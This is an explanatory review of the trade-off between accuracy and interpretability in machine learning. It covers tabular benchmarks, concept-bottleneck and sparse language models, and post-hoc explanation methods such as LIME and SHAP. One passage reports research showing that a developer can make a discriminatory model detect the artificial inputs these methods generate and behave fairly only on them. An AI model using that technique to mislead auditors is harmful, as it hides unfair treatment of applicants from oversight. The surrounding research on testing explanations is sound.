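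When the leaderboard opened, the best version of the EBM had 1,292 points. LightGBM, a popular form of gradient boosting, had 1,532, and the leading neural network had 1,569. The 240-point gap means that the EBM should beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. The comparison was fair to the EBM, since its developers helped choose the settings and some of its runs continued past the one-hour time limit. Kübler's claim that the EBM is as accurate as gradient boosting was therefore already too strong as a statement about averages. Results varied across individual datasets, and the EBM and the leading neural network each came first on one of the 51.

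In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reprint the leaderboard as it stood in late October 2026, with 99 entries. They developed one of the competing foundation models, but their figures for rival systems agree closely with those that other developers report. For example, they give TabPFN-3.5 1,859 points, and its developers' own paper, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), reports 1,866. Foundation models hold all of the top ten places.

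| Elo rating, October 2026 | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM (additive) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

By these ratings, the EBM should beat LightGBM on about 34% of classification datasets but only 11% of regression datasets. It should beat Kumo-Tabular, the overall leader, on about 2% of all datasets. The overall gap to LightGBM is smaller than in 2025, but Elo ratings depend on all the models compared, so the smaller gap does not mean that additive models have been catching up.

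Elo ratings count wins but don't measure their size. A bank would care more about a second measure on the leaderboard, "improvability", which is the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset has a lower error than the method being rated. For classification, it is 22% for the EBM, 19% for LightGBM and 6% for Kumo-Tabular. For datasets with two outcomes, TabArena defines the error as 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on a bank's loans, its error would be 0.20. If the bank's data were typical, the best available method would have an error of about 0.156, or an AUC of 0.844. A rough calculation from the same averages gives LightGBM an AUC of about 0.807.

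The older comparisons therefore support a narrower conclusion. Replacing gradient boosting with an additive model sacrifices little performance in classification, which is broadly what Kruschel and colleagues concluded, but replacing the best black box now sacrifices several times as much. The gap is also clearly larger in regression. Several of TabArena's regression tasks concern physical quantities, such as the strength of concrete or the noise of an aerofoil, where chance probably plays a smaller part than in loan repayment. This would fit the argument that noisy data favour simple models. On average, DARPA's assumption of a tension between accuracy and explainability describes tabular data better in 2026 than it did in 2016.

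A lender cannot infer from an average over 51 datasets what it would lose on its own records. TabArena's maintainers chose only datasets where a random split into training and test cases makes sense, whereas a bank trains on past applicants and lends to future ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes splits by time, but the EBM is not among the 41 methods for which Cheng and colleagues report results. Erickson and colleagues also acknowledge that, for TabArena, they tested every method without creating better inputs from the data, so their results leave out the gains from reprocessing data that Rudin stressed.

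### How explainable people find each kind of model

The benchmarks provide much less information about explainability, the second axis of DARPA's chart, than about performance. In most of them, a model counts as interpretable because of its type. This is a problem for the EBM entry in the table above, which is a weighted mixture of several EBMs with different settings. These EBMs may use different feature pairs, so the mixture may require more plots than any one of them. A single EBM with tuned settings, which is closer to what a loan officer could read, scored 1,220.

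Billa and colleagues hold that nobody can compare interpretability objectively across different types of model, and they measure it only within a type, by counting the terms in a linear formula or the nodes in a tree. They still had to decide which methods to include, and they included nearest-neighbour prediction, which finds the most similar past cases and copies their outcomes. That procedure is simple to state, but a person may struggle to see why two applicants with dozens of recorded characteristics count as similar. They did find a trade-off within one type, where polynomial regression was more accurate than plain linear regression but produced formulas that were much longer and harder to read.

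In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) tried to put different types of model on one interpretability scale by combining objective measures, such as the number of parameters, with people's subjective rankings. They then used the models to predict bicycle traffic in four cities. Among the interpretable models, those ranked as easier to interpret predicted significantly worse, but they found no such relationship among the black boxes. This supports the chart for interpretable models only, and the evidence comes from one kind of data and a scale that the researchers designed themselves. It also suggests that a team that has already accepted a black box gains no accuracy by choosing a particularly opaque one.

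*Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with people who might use such systems. In the first, the researchers measured the performance of five common types of model on two datasets and asked participants to rate how explainable each type was. The ratings declined much less gradually from the simplest models to the most complex than the chart suggests, and the pattern varied with the complexity of the data. Computer scientists' assumptions about which models are inherently interpretable poorly predicted the participants' ratings.

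In the second experiment, the researchers added post-hoc explanations to complex models. This could raise the ratings, but the effect depended heavily on the type of explanation. A model's place on the explainability axis therefore depends partly on how designers present it, which a chart of model types cannot show. Presentation probably matters for an EBM too, since its 33 plots might confuse an officer who could easily follow a five-line sum for one applicant.

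These ratings measure how explainable a model seems to participants, but not whether it helps them make better decisions, since a participant can find a decision tree clear and still misread it.

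## Measurements on image and language models built to be interpretable

An additive model can show a loan officer how income affects a score because income means something by itself. A separate curve for every pixel of a photograph would explain nothing, because a single pixel has no such meaning. Researchers who want interpretable models for images or language therefore usually keep the neural network and constrain what happens inside it, much as DARPA proposed under the name "deep explanation". Some make the network compute its output from quantities that people can name. Others limit the connections or signals inside the network so that people can trace them.

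### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. First, a neural network scores the input on a list of concepts that people have chosen. Then a second function, often a simple weighted sum, predicts the answer from those scores alone. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answers.

Suppose the model must tell a downy woodpecker from a hairy woodpecker. The two birds look alike, but the hairy woodpecker has a longer bill. With invented numbers, the second step might look like this:

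| Concept | Score from the photograph | Weight for "downy" | Weight for "hairy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch on the head | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| White back | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Long bill | 0.2 | −2 | 2 |
| Constant | | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The model multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so "downy" gets 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.3, "hairy" gets 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 2 = 0.1, and the model outputs "downy". A birdwatcher who sees that the bill is long can change that score from 0.2 to 1. The totals then become −0.3 and 1.7, and the output changes to "hairy" without any retraining. The first step remains a black box, because nobody can see how the network got 0.2 from the pixels.

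Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020 and tested them on knee X-rays and photographs of birds, where they were about as accurate as ordinary networks. Both tasks suited the method because experts already had names for the relevant features, such as bone spurs and wing colours. Later results have been less favourable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models with built-in interpretability, reports that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they can discard useful information that the chosen concepts miss. The woodpecker model above, for example, cannot use the bird's size.

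Developers can recover some of this accuracy by adding a side channel, a set of unlabelled quantities that the second step may also use. Part of each answer then depends on these unlabelled quantities. The side channel might also duplicate a named concept. That concept's score could then look important while the model relied on the copy. Some developers therefore train the side channel to contain no information about the named concepts.

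Information can also leak through the concept scores. If developers train both steps together, the network may learn to give short bills a "long bill" score of 0.20 in gardens and 0.35 in forests, because the photographs from forests more often show hairy woodpeckers. The sum is still exact, and changing the score still changes the answer by the expected amount, but "long bill" no longer fully describes what the score measures. One remedy is to train the second step on the correct concept labels instead of the network's scores, so that training no longer rewards the network for encoding extra information in them.

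### Forcing most weights to zero

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers look for the features a network represents and for circuits, the connected parts that carry out a particular computation.

Interpretability researchers usually study networks that are already trained, which is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent superposition during training. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models)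 on Python code and forced most of the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. After every training update, keep the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. The share of weights kept starts at 100% and usually reaches its target halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.
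2. Choose a narrow task with two possible answers. The researchers wrote 20 of these, such as deciding whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark.
3. Search for the smallest set of parts that can do the task. The search gives each part an on–off switch and penalises both wrong answers and the number of parts left on. A part that is off outputs its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input.
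4. Test the resulting circuit by ablation, which means disabling parts and measuring the effect. The circuit should still do the task when everything else is off, and the network should fail when only the circuit is off.

The circuits passed both tests and were about 16 times smaller than circuits for the same tasks in a dense model (one with no forced zeros) that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron marks the position of an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, finds the marked position and copies the type.

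The researchers used another circuit to predict mistakes. A model determined whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If that description was right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a circuit, because the prediction could have failed. However, the researchers analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. Even so, the bracket circuit was messy, with about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network when counted with some helper parts that the simplified description leaves out.

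### The capability–interpretability frontier

Gunning's chart for DARPA had no units, but Gao and colleagues measured both of its axes for their models. They measured capability by the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of code, and interpretability by the average number of connections in the circuits for the 20 tasks. The frontier is the set of best combinations of the two that they could reach.

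In networks with the same total number of weights, setting more weights to zero traded capability for interpretability, because it made the circuits smaller but increased the loss. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. A larger network offers more places to put the same number of connections, so training can find a better arrangement.

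This progress stalled at tens of millions of nonzero weights, beyond which the researchers struggled to keep the models interpretable. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense ones. Better methods could remove some of this inefficiency, but the researchers think sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

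They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal signals of each into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

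### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. They set one weight to zero and found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for recognising such places, for instance that the text contains a word about speaking, like "called" or "shouted".

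To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight increases the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss by 8, the rule recovers 0.8 of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss by 1, only 0.1 of the effect lies outside the rule. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that applied to more than half of all positions failed automatically, because a rule that applied everywhere would otherwise pass for every weight.

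In the strictest test, which used ten fresh samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models passed. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. Pythia's pass rate was much higher, 12%, on the text used to write the rules.

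Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to describe, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no short description that passed the test. Among weights with a large effect, roughly a quarter passed in the sparse models. The test is also limited because a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### A cheaper constraint on signals

The Parity Transformer restricts the signals inside the network and leaves its weights dense. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) designed it to reduce the drawbacks of making a transformer interpretable, and describe it in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which normally receives a list of one or two thousand numbers. Here, the network first rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary,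 and the feed-forward part receives only that combination.

Storing and searching a large dictionary at every layer would take too much memory and time. Mack and colleagues avoid storing it by computing each feature's pattern from its index number. Each entry in the pattern depends on the parity of certain binary digits of the index. The entry is positive if those digits include an even number of ones and negative if they include an odd number. Feature 11, for example, is 1011 in binary, so an entry that depends on the first and third digits (1 and 1) is positive, and one that depends on the first and second (1 and 0) is negative. The patterns are nearly independent of each other and stay fixed while the network learns what to use each one for. To save time, the network first searches a small set of features and then considers only those linked to the best matches.

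Mack and colleagues trained versions with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger one needed 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) to reach roughly the same loss as an ordinary transformer trained on 3 billion, or 6.7 times as many. It also took 1.22 times as long per token, so training took about 8 times as long overall. A small version needed 9.4 times as many tokens and 1.47 times as long per token, so its training took about 14 times as long. Mack and colleagues report this range of 8 to 14, but by their own figures a small version with a deeper dictionary comes to about 19.

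They compared the result with a less demanding alternative: training an ordinary transformer, then fitting a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the finished model's internal signals as combinations of a few features. On three tasks that earlier researchers had analysed, such as choosing between "he" and "she", the Parity Transformer's answer changed after fewer edits to its features. Its features were also slightly better for detecting properties of a text (0.80 against 0.79 for the better autoencoder). But they scored lower on a test of how well a language model could explain them (0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for the autoencoders), so features that the network is guaranteed to use are not always easier to name. That guarantee also covers only the feed-forward parts. When the researchers tried the same constraint on attention, the features became less interpretable.

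### Steerling, a language model with named concepts

The largest model in this group, Steerling-8B, is a concept bottleneck with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, which built and released the model, so they have a stake in the results. They argue that ordinary training does nothing to make post-hoc explanations, including a model's written reasoning, match the model's computation, and that developers should build explanations into training instead.

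Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in blocks of 64 tokens and does not have to write from left to right. Its concept module sits between the main network and the final layer, which scores the possible words. The module splits the network's last internal state into three parts:

- *Known concepts*, of which there are more than 33,000, each with a name and a description.
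- *Unknown concepts*, about three times as many, which the model learns by itself and which have no names.
- *The residual*, which contains whatever the concepts miss.

Each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, which the final layer adds together. With invented numbers, the word "bond" in a chemistry text might score 6.0, with 3.0 from known concepts, 2.2 from unknown concepts and 0.8 from the residual. A user could then see which known concepts made up the 3.0. Guide Labs fixed the list of concept names in advance, which also gives every training run the same vocabulary, even though equally accurate models can differ internally (the Rashomon effect).

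No suitable list of concepts existed, so the company made one. A language model attached about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages, and the developers merged these tags into the final list. They then trained a classifier to label the training data, about 11 billion passages. The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web pages and synthetic question-and-answer versions of them, with smaller amounts of scientific writing, mathematics and code. The model was weak at mathematics and code, so the developers trained it on another 150 billion tokens with more of both.

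The next table compares Steerling's scores with those of other open models of similar size. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and instruction training teaches a model to answer requests.

| Model | MMLU | Average of 7 tests | Average of 6 tests after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
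| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling's average score is about 11% below the mean of the other six models, close to the roughly 10% that Madsen and colleagues emphasise. After instruction training, it is about 26% below the mean of the five models with reported scores. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, which could account for some or all of the difference, so the table cannot show how much the concept module lowers the scores.

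### Whether capability and interpretability rise together

Madsen and colleagues tested the module's effect on performance more directly by training smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that it reduces performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale. However, the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter network, compared with 4% in Steerling, so the smallest models with concepts perform badly for their size. This makes their improvement with scale look steeper than it should, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiments are decent evidence that the reduction in performance doesn't grow rapidly with scale, but they don't establish how large it is at eight billion parameters.

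The company's boldest claim is that interpretability improves along with capability. In the smaller models, four measures got better with more computation: how accurately the model detected labelled concepts, how well it kept known and unknown concepts apart, how much of each word's score came from concepts, and how closely the words that a concept promoted matched its name. (A language model judged the last of these.)

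The trend was less consistent in Steerling's main training run. The match between words and names peaked in the first third, and known and unknown concepts became entangled in the last third. MMLU scores fell after the midpoint. The developers blamed the training schedule, and the additional training corrected much of the problem.

They also had to choose between capability and interpretability. Without the residual, every score would have come entirely from concepts, but removing it made the model so much less capable that they kept the residual. This is compatible with their claim about scale because, as with the weight-sparse models, a larger model can improve on both measures while developers still have to trade one against the other at any given size.

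### Whether the named concepts drive the output

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model's release, raises a more basic objection. Guide Labs trains the concept activations to match labels, and according to the post, this could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. For instance, the model might learn to activate "chemistry" whenever a text is about chemistry but generate its words without using that concept.

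The design partly addresses this, because concept activations feed directly into the word scores, so changing one changes the scores by a known amount. That amount could still be very small. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 0.876 of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes the unknown concepts. In the "bond" example, the concepts' share is (3.0 + 2.2) / 6.0, or 0.87. It would be the same if the known concepts contributed 0.2 and the unknown ones 5.0, although the explanation would then be nearly useless. The share of the known concepts alone would be more informative.

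The researchers also tested steering, in which they add a concept's direction to the network's internal state and check whether the text moves towards that concept. A language model rated the presence of the concept from 0 to 2. After the main training run, the average rating was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt described the concept, and 1.07 with steering. Text quality was lower with steering (0.97) than with the prompt (1.59), and some rarer concepts never became active, however strong the steering. The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering, and its ratings with steering rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

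These results show that many named concepts can influence the output when someone amplifies them, but not how much the concepts matter when nobody intervenes. A more direct test would remove the known concepts' contributions from ordinary predictions and measure how much worse the model performs.

Even a good result on that test would cover only the last step. The main network, which has about 96% of the parameters, computes the concept activations in a way nobody can interpret. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

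### Different scales and different meanings of "interpretable"

All of these models are far smaller than today's strongest systems. Leading developers generally don't publish the sizes of their models, but the computation used in training allows a rough comparison. Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵, about 130 times as many, to identify the most capable general-purpose models. Gao and colleagues hope that future sparse models will reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and has 175 billion parameters.

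| Model | Largest size | What the researchers count as interpretable | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | A small circuit is enough for each simple task | 100–1,000 times the computation, in training and use |
| Parity Transformer | 1.3 billion parameters | Feed-forward parts receive only a few features at a time | 8–14 times the training cost |
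| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Each word's score is a sum of concept contributions and a residual | A "small, fixed" cost in smaller models |

The penalty for interpretability is smaller in the larger models, but their constraints also cover less of the network, so the trend is not evidence that the penalty shrinks with scale. A weight-sparse transformer constrains every connection, the Parity Transformer constrains the input to one part of each layer, and Steerling constrains only the step before the output. A model could do well by one of these definitions of interpretability and badly by another. For example, Steerling's concept contributions do not imply that it has small circuits, and a small circuit need not contain any named concepts.

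None of the definitions measures whether users understand a model better. In Guide Labs' study of its concept names, participants rated the automatic names a better fit than human-written names, by 3.98 to 3.50 out of 5. They compared the names with lists of typical words and did not try to understand or predict Steerling's output.

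## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

A bank could use the best available tabular foundation model instead of building an interpretable one, and attach a post-hoc explanation to every loan decision. How much this helps depends on how faithful the explanations are to the model. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, but this leaves open how far the common methods fall short, and for which purposes. To judge that, the bank first needs to know what each method computes.

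### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a black box in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, since it needs only inputs and outputs. For a loan application, it works roughly like this:

1. Make a few thousand altered copies of the application, each with some values changed.
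2. Run the black box on every copy and record the scores.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the real application. A copy at distance D gets the weight e^(−D²/σ²), where the developer chooses the width σ.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, so that close copies count most.
5. Present the weights in that sum as the explanation.

LIME uses altered copies of the input, leaving out words from text and greying out patches of photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The explanation was only approximate, but it exposed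 a quirk of the dataset that the classifier had learned.

The width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. Suppose a model's predicted risk is flat until debt reaches 40% of income and then rises steeply. For an applicant at 35%, a narrow neighbourhood gives debt a weight of zero, while a wide one gives it a positive weight. Both weights describe the model correctly, but over different ranges of debt.

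Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that matches it faithfully. The features used in the explanation can also be unsuitable. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of image patches can explain why. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the simple model fits the altered copies, which would at least warn them when the fit is poor.

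### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs using a rule from game theory. The rule was meant to divide joint earnings among players according to what each contributed. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the earnings are the model's output.

Suppose a model predicts default from two inputs, A (missed payments) and B (debt). For one applicant, it gives these outputs:

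| Inputs that the model knows | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

If A comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.20. If A comes after B, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.60, a contribution of 0.40. A's Shapley value is the average, 0.30. B contributes 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between the risk with both A and B (0.60) and the risk with neither (0.10).

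With M inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could arrive:

value of input i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of those inputs. The 23 inputs in the FICO data have about 8.4 million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that a version of LIME's regression also produces Shapley values when it uses a particular set of weights instead of the closeness rule.

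Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, an absent input gets a score of zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. This is a reason to use Shapley values if one wants to divide a prediction among its inputs, but it does not establish that the scores answer the questions people ask.

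In the example, A and B together add 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this extra risk equally. A different model with outputs of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.60 has no such extra risk, yet its Shapley values are also 0.30 and 0.20. A loan officer who saw only the Shapley values could not tell these models apart.

Another difficulty is how to leave an input out, since most models cannot run with one missing. SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. If the software draws these values without considering the known inputs, it may test the model on impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. If it draws only values that fit the known inputs, it can credit an input that the model does not use. For example, in a model that uses only income, a postcode that predicts income would get a share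 of the score.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Ideally, the change is as small as possible, but Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several alternatives because the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change.

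The bank can easily check such a statement by editing the application and running the model again. The statement is therefore faithful to the model for that one change, but it does not show how the model reached either result. It also assumes that everything else stays the same. An applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her years with her employer, which may count against her in the model. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together.

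### Heat maps from randomised networks

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a prediction, but users cannot directly check whether they did. People tend to trust a heat map when it highlights the right object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of heat maps that are meant to explain image classifiers. The first replaces a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that explains the network should change a lot. The second trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps should differ from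 those of a properly trained one.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly | Passed |
| GradCAM | Does the same for the network's last convolutional layer, giving a coarser map | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
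| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Failed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Multiply gradients by pixel values, or by the difference from a blank image | Mixed |

The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For the methods with mixed results, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomised, because multiplying by the pixel values reproduces the picture in the map whatever the gradient is. The signs, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, were soon scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images strikingly like some of the heat maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed.

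An explanation method that fails this test is unsuitable for debugging a model, but passing is only weak evidence that its explanations match the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as the bare minimum for an explanation method. A program that generated random speckles from the network's weights would pass, because changing the weights would change the speckles. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of heat maps for time series, notes that the results also depend on the data used, as Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021, so the test alone cannot rank methods.

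Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heat maps of HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable, changed greatly when its developers randomised all its blocks.

A more demanding test removes the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's performance drops. But a photograph with parts greyed out is unlike the images the network was trained on, and performance may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues therefore retrain the model without the supposedly important features. Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people who need explanations often have no access to the model, so they cannot retrain it. Retraining also produces a new model, which may work differently from the one the explanation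 described.

Unrealistic inputs also make deception possible. Krishna and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can manipulate the explanations from LIME and SHAP. A discriminatory model can learn to recognise the artificial applications these methods generate and treat them fairly, while still discriminating against real applicants.

### Different explanations of the same prediction

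Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets. Their measures included how many of the most important features two explanations shared, and whether those features had the same order and sign. On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants (a negative rank correlation). On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words at the same rank.

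Some of these scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven features in the COMPAS data. Two random lists of five would share 3.6 features on average, so a score of 71% on shared features is no better than chance. They also found stronger disagreement on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and they acknowledge that a longer list of features makes matches less likely.

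Some methods agreed closely. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel. On the tabular data, some pairs of methods consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed.

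This pattern suggests that the methods often measure different things. For the applicant with a debt of 35% in the LIME example, the gradient for debt is zero because a slightly larger debt would not change the score. SHAP compares her with other applicants, and if many of them have debts above 40%, it counts her debt as lowering the risk. An officer who reads both results as "the importance of debt" will see a contradiction, although neither is an error. In a follow-up study, 86% of practitioners' responses showed that they either chose between conflicting explanations arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

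Agreement between explanation methods would not prove that their explanations are faithful, since two methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. The developer can set how much agreement to aim for. This changes the model to suit the methods. It might make the model simpler and the explanations more accurate, but the developer would have to test that separately.

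Explanations can also vary because the models do. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) applied SHAP to different models that performed similarly well (a Rashomon set) on five public datasets. With fewer than 128 training cases, the explanations varied widely, and they gradually converged as the training set grew. Models in the same Rashomon set can rely on different inputs, so the variation at small sample sizes is not evidence that SHAP is unfaithful to them.

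### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a limit on what people can learn from scores like SHAP's. They consider someone who wants to know how a model would respond to a small change in one input, such as an applicant asking whether less debt would lower her predicted risk, or a hospital asking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

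The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over comparison data, such as the training set. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method scores each input as if it were the only input.

A model with one input shows how the proof works. Suppose debt is the only input, the applicant's debt is 30% of her income, her predicted risk is 0.40, and the average risk is 0.25. Completeness then fixes the score for debt at 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. But the score would be the same in both of these models:

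- In one model, the risk rises from 0.35 to 0.45 as debt goes from 25% to 35%.
- In another, it falls from 0.45 to 0.35 over the same range.

Both models can have an average prediction of 0.25, because their predictions for people with much larger or smaller debts can offset any difference. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the positive score whether to pay off debt or take on more. By linearity, the same construction works for models with many inputs.

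The general result is that for any rule that relies only on these scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule is guaranteed to detect a falling model with a probability of at least 80%, its guaranteed probability of recognising a rising one cannot exceed 20%. Randomly guessing "falling" 80% of the time and "rising" 20% of the time, without using the scores, gives the same guarantees.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that some of the comparison data lie outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models can combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

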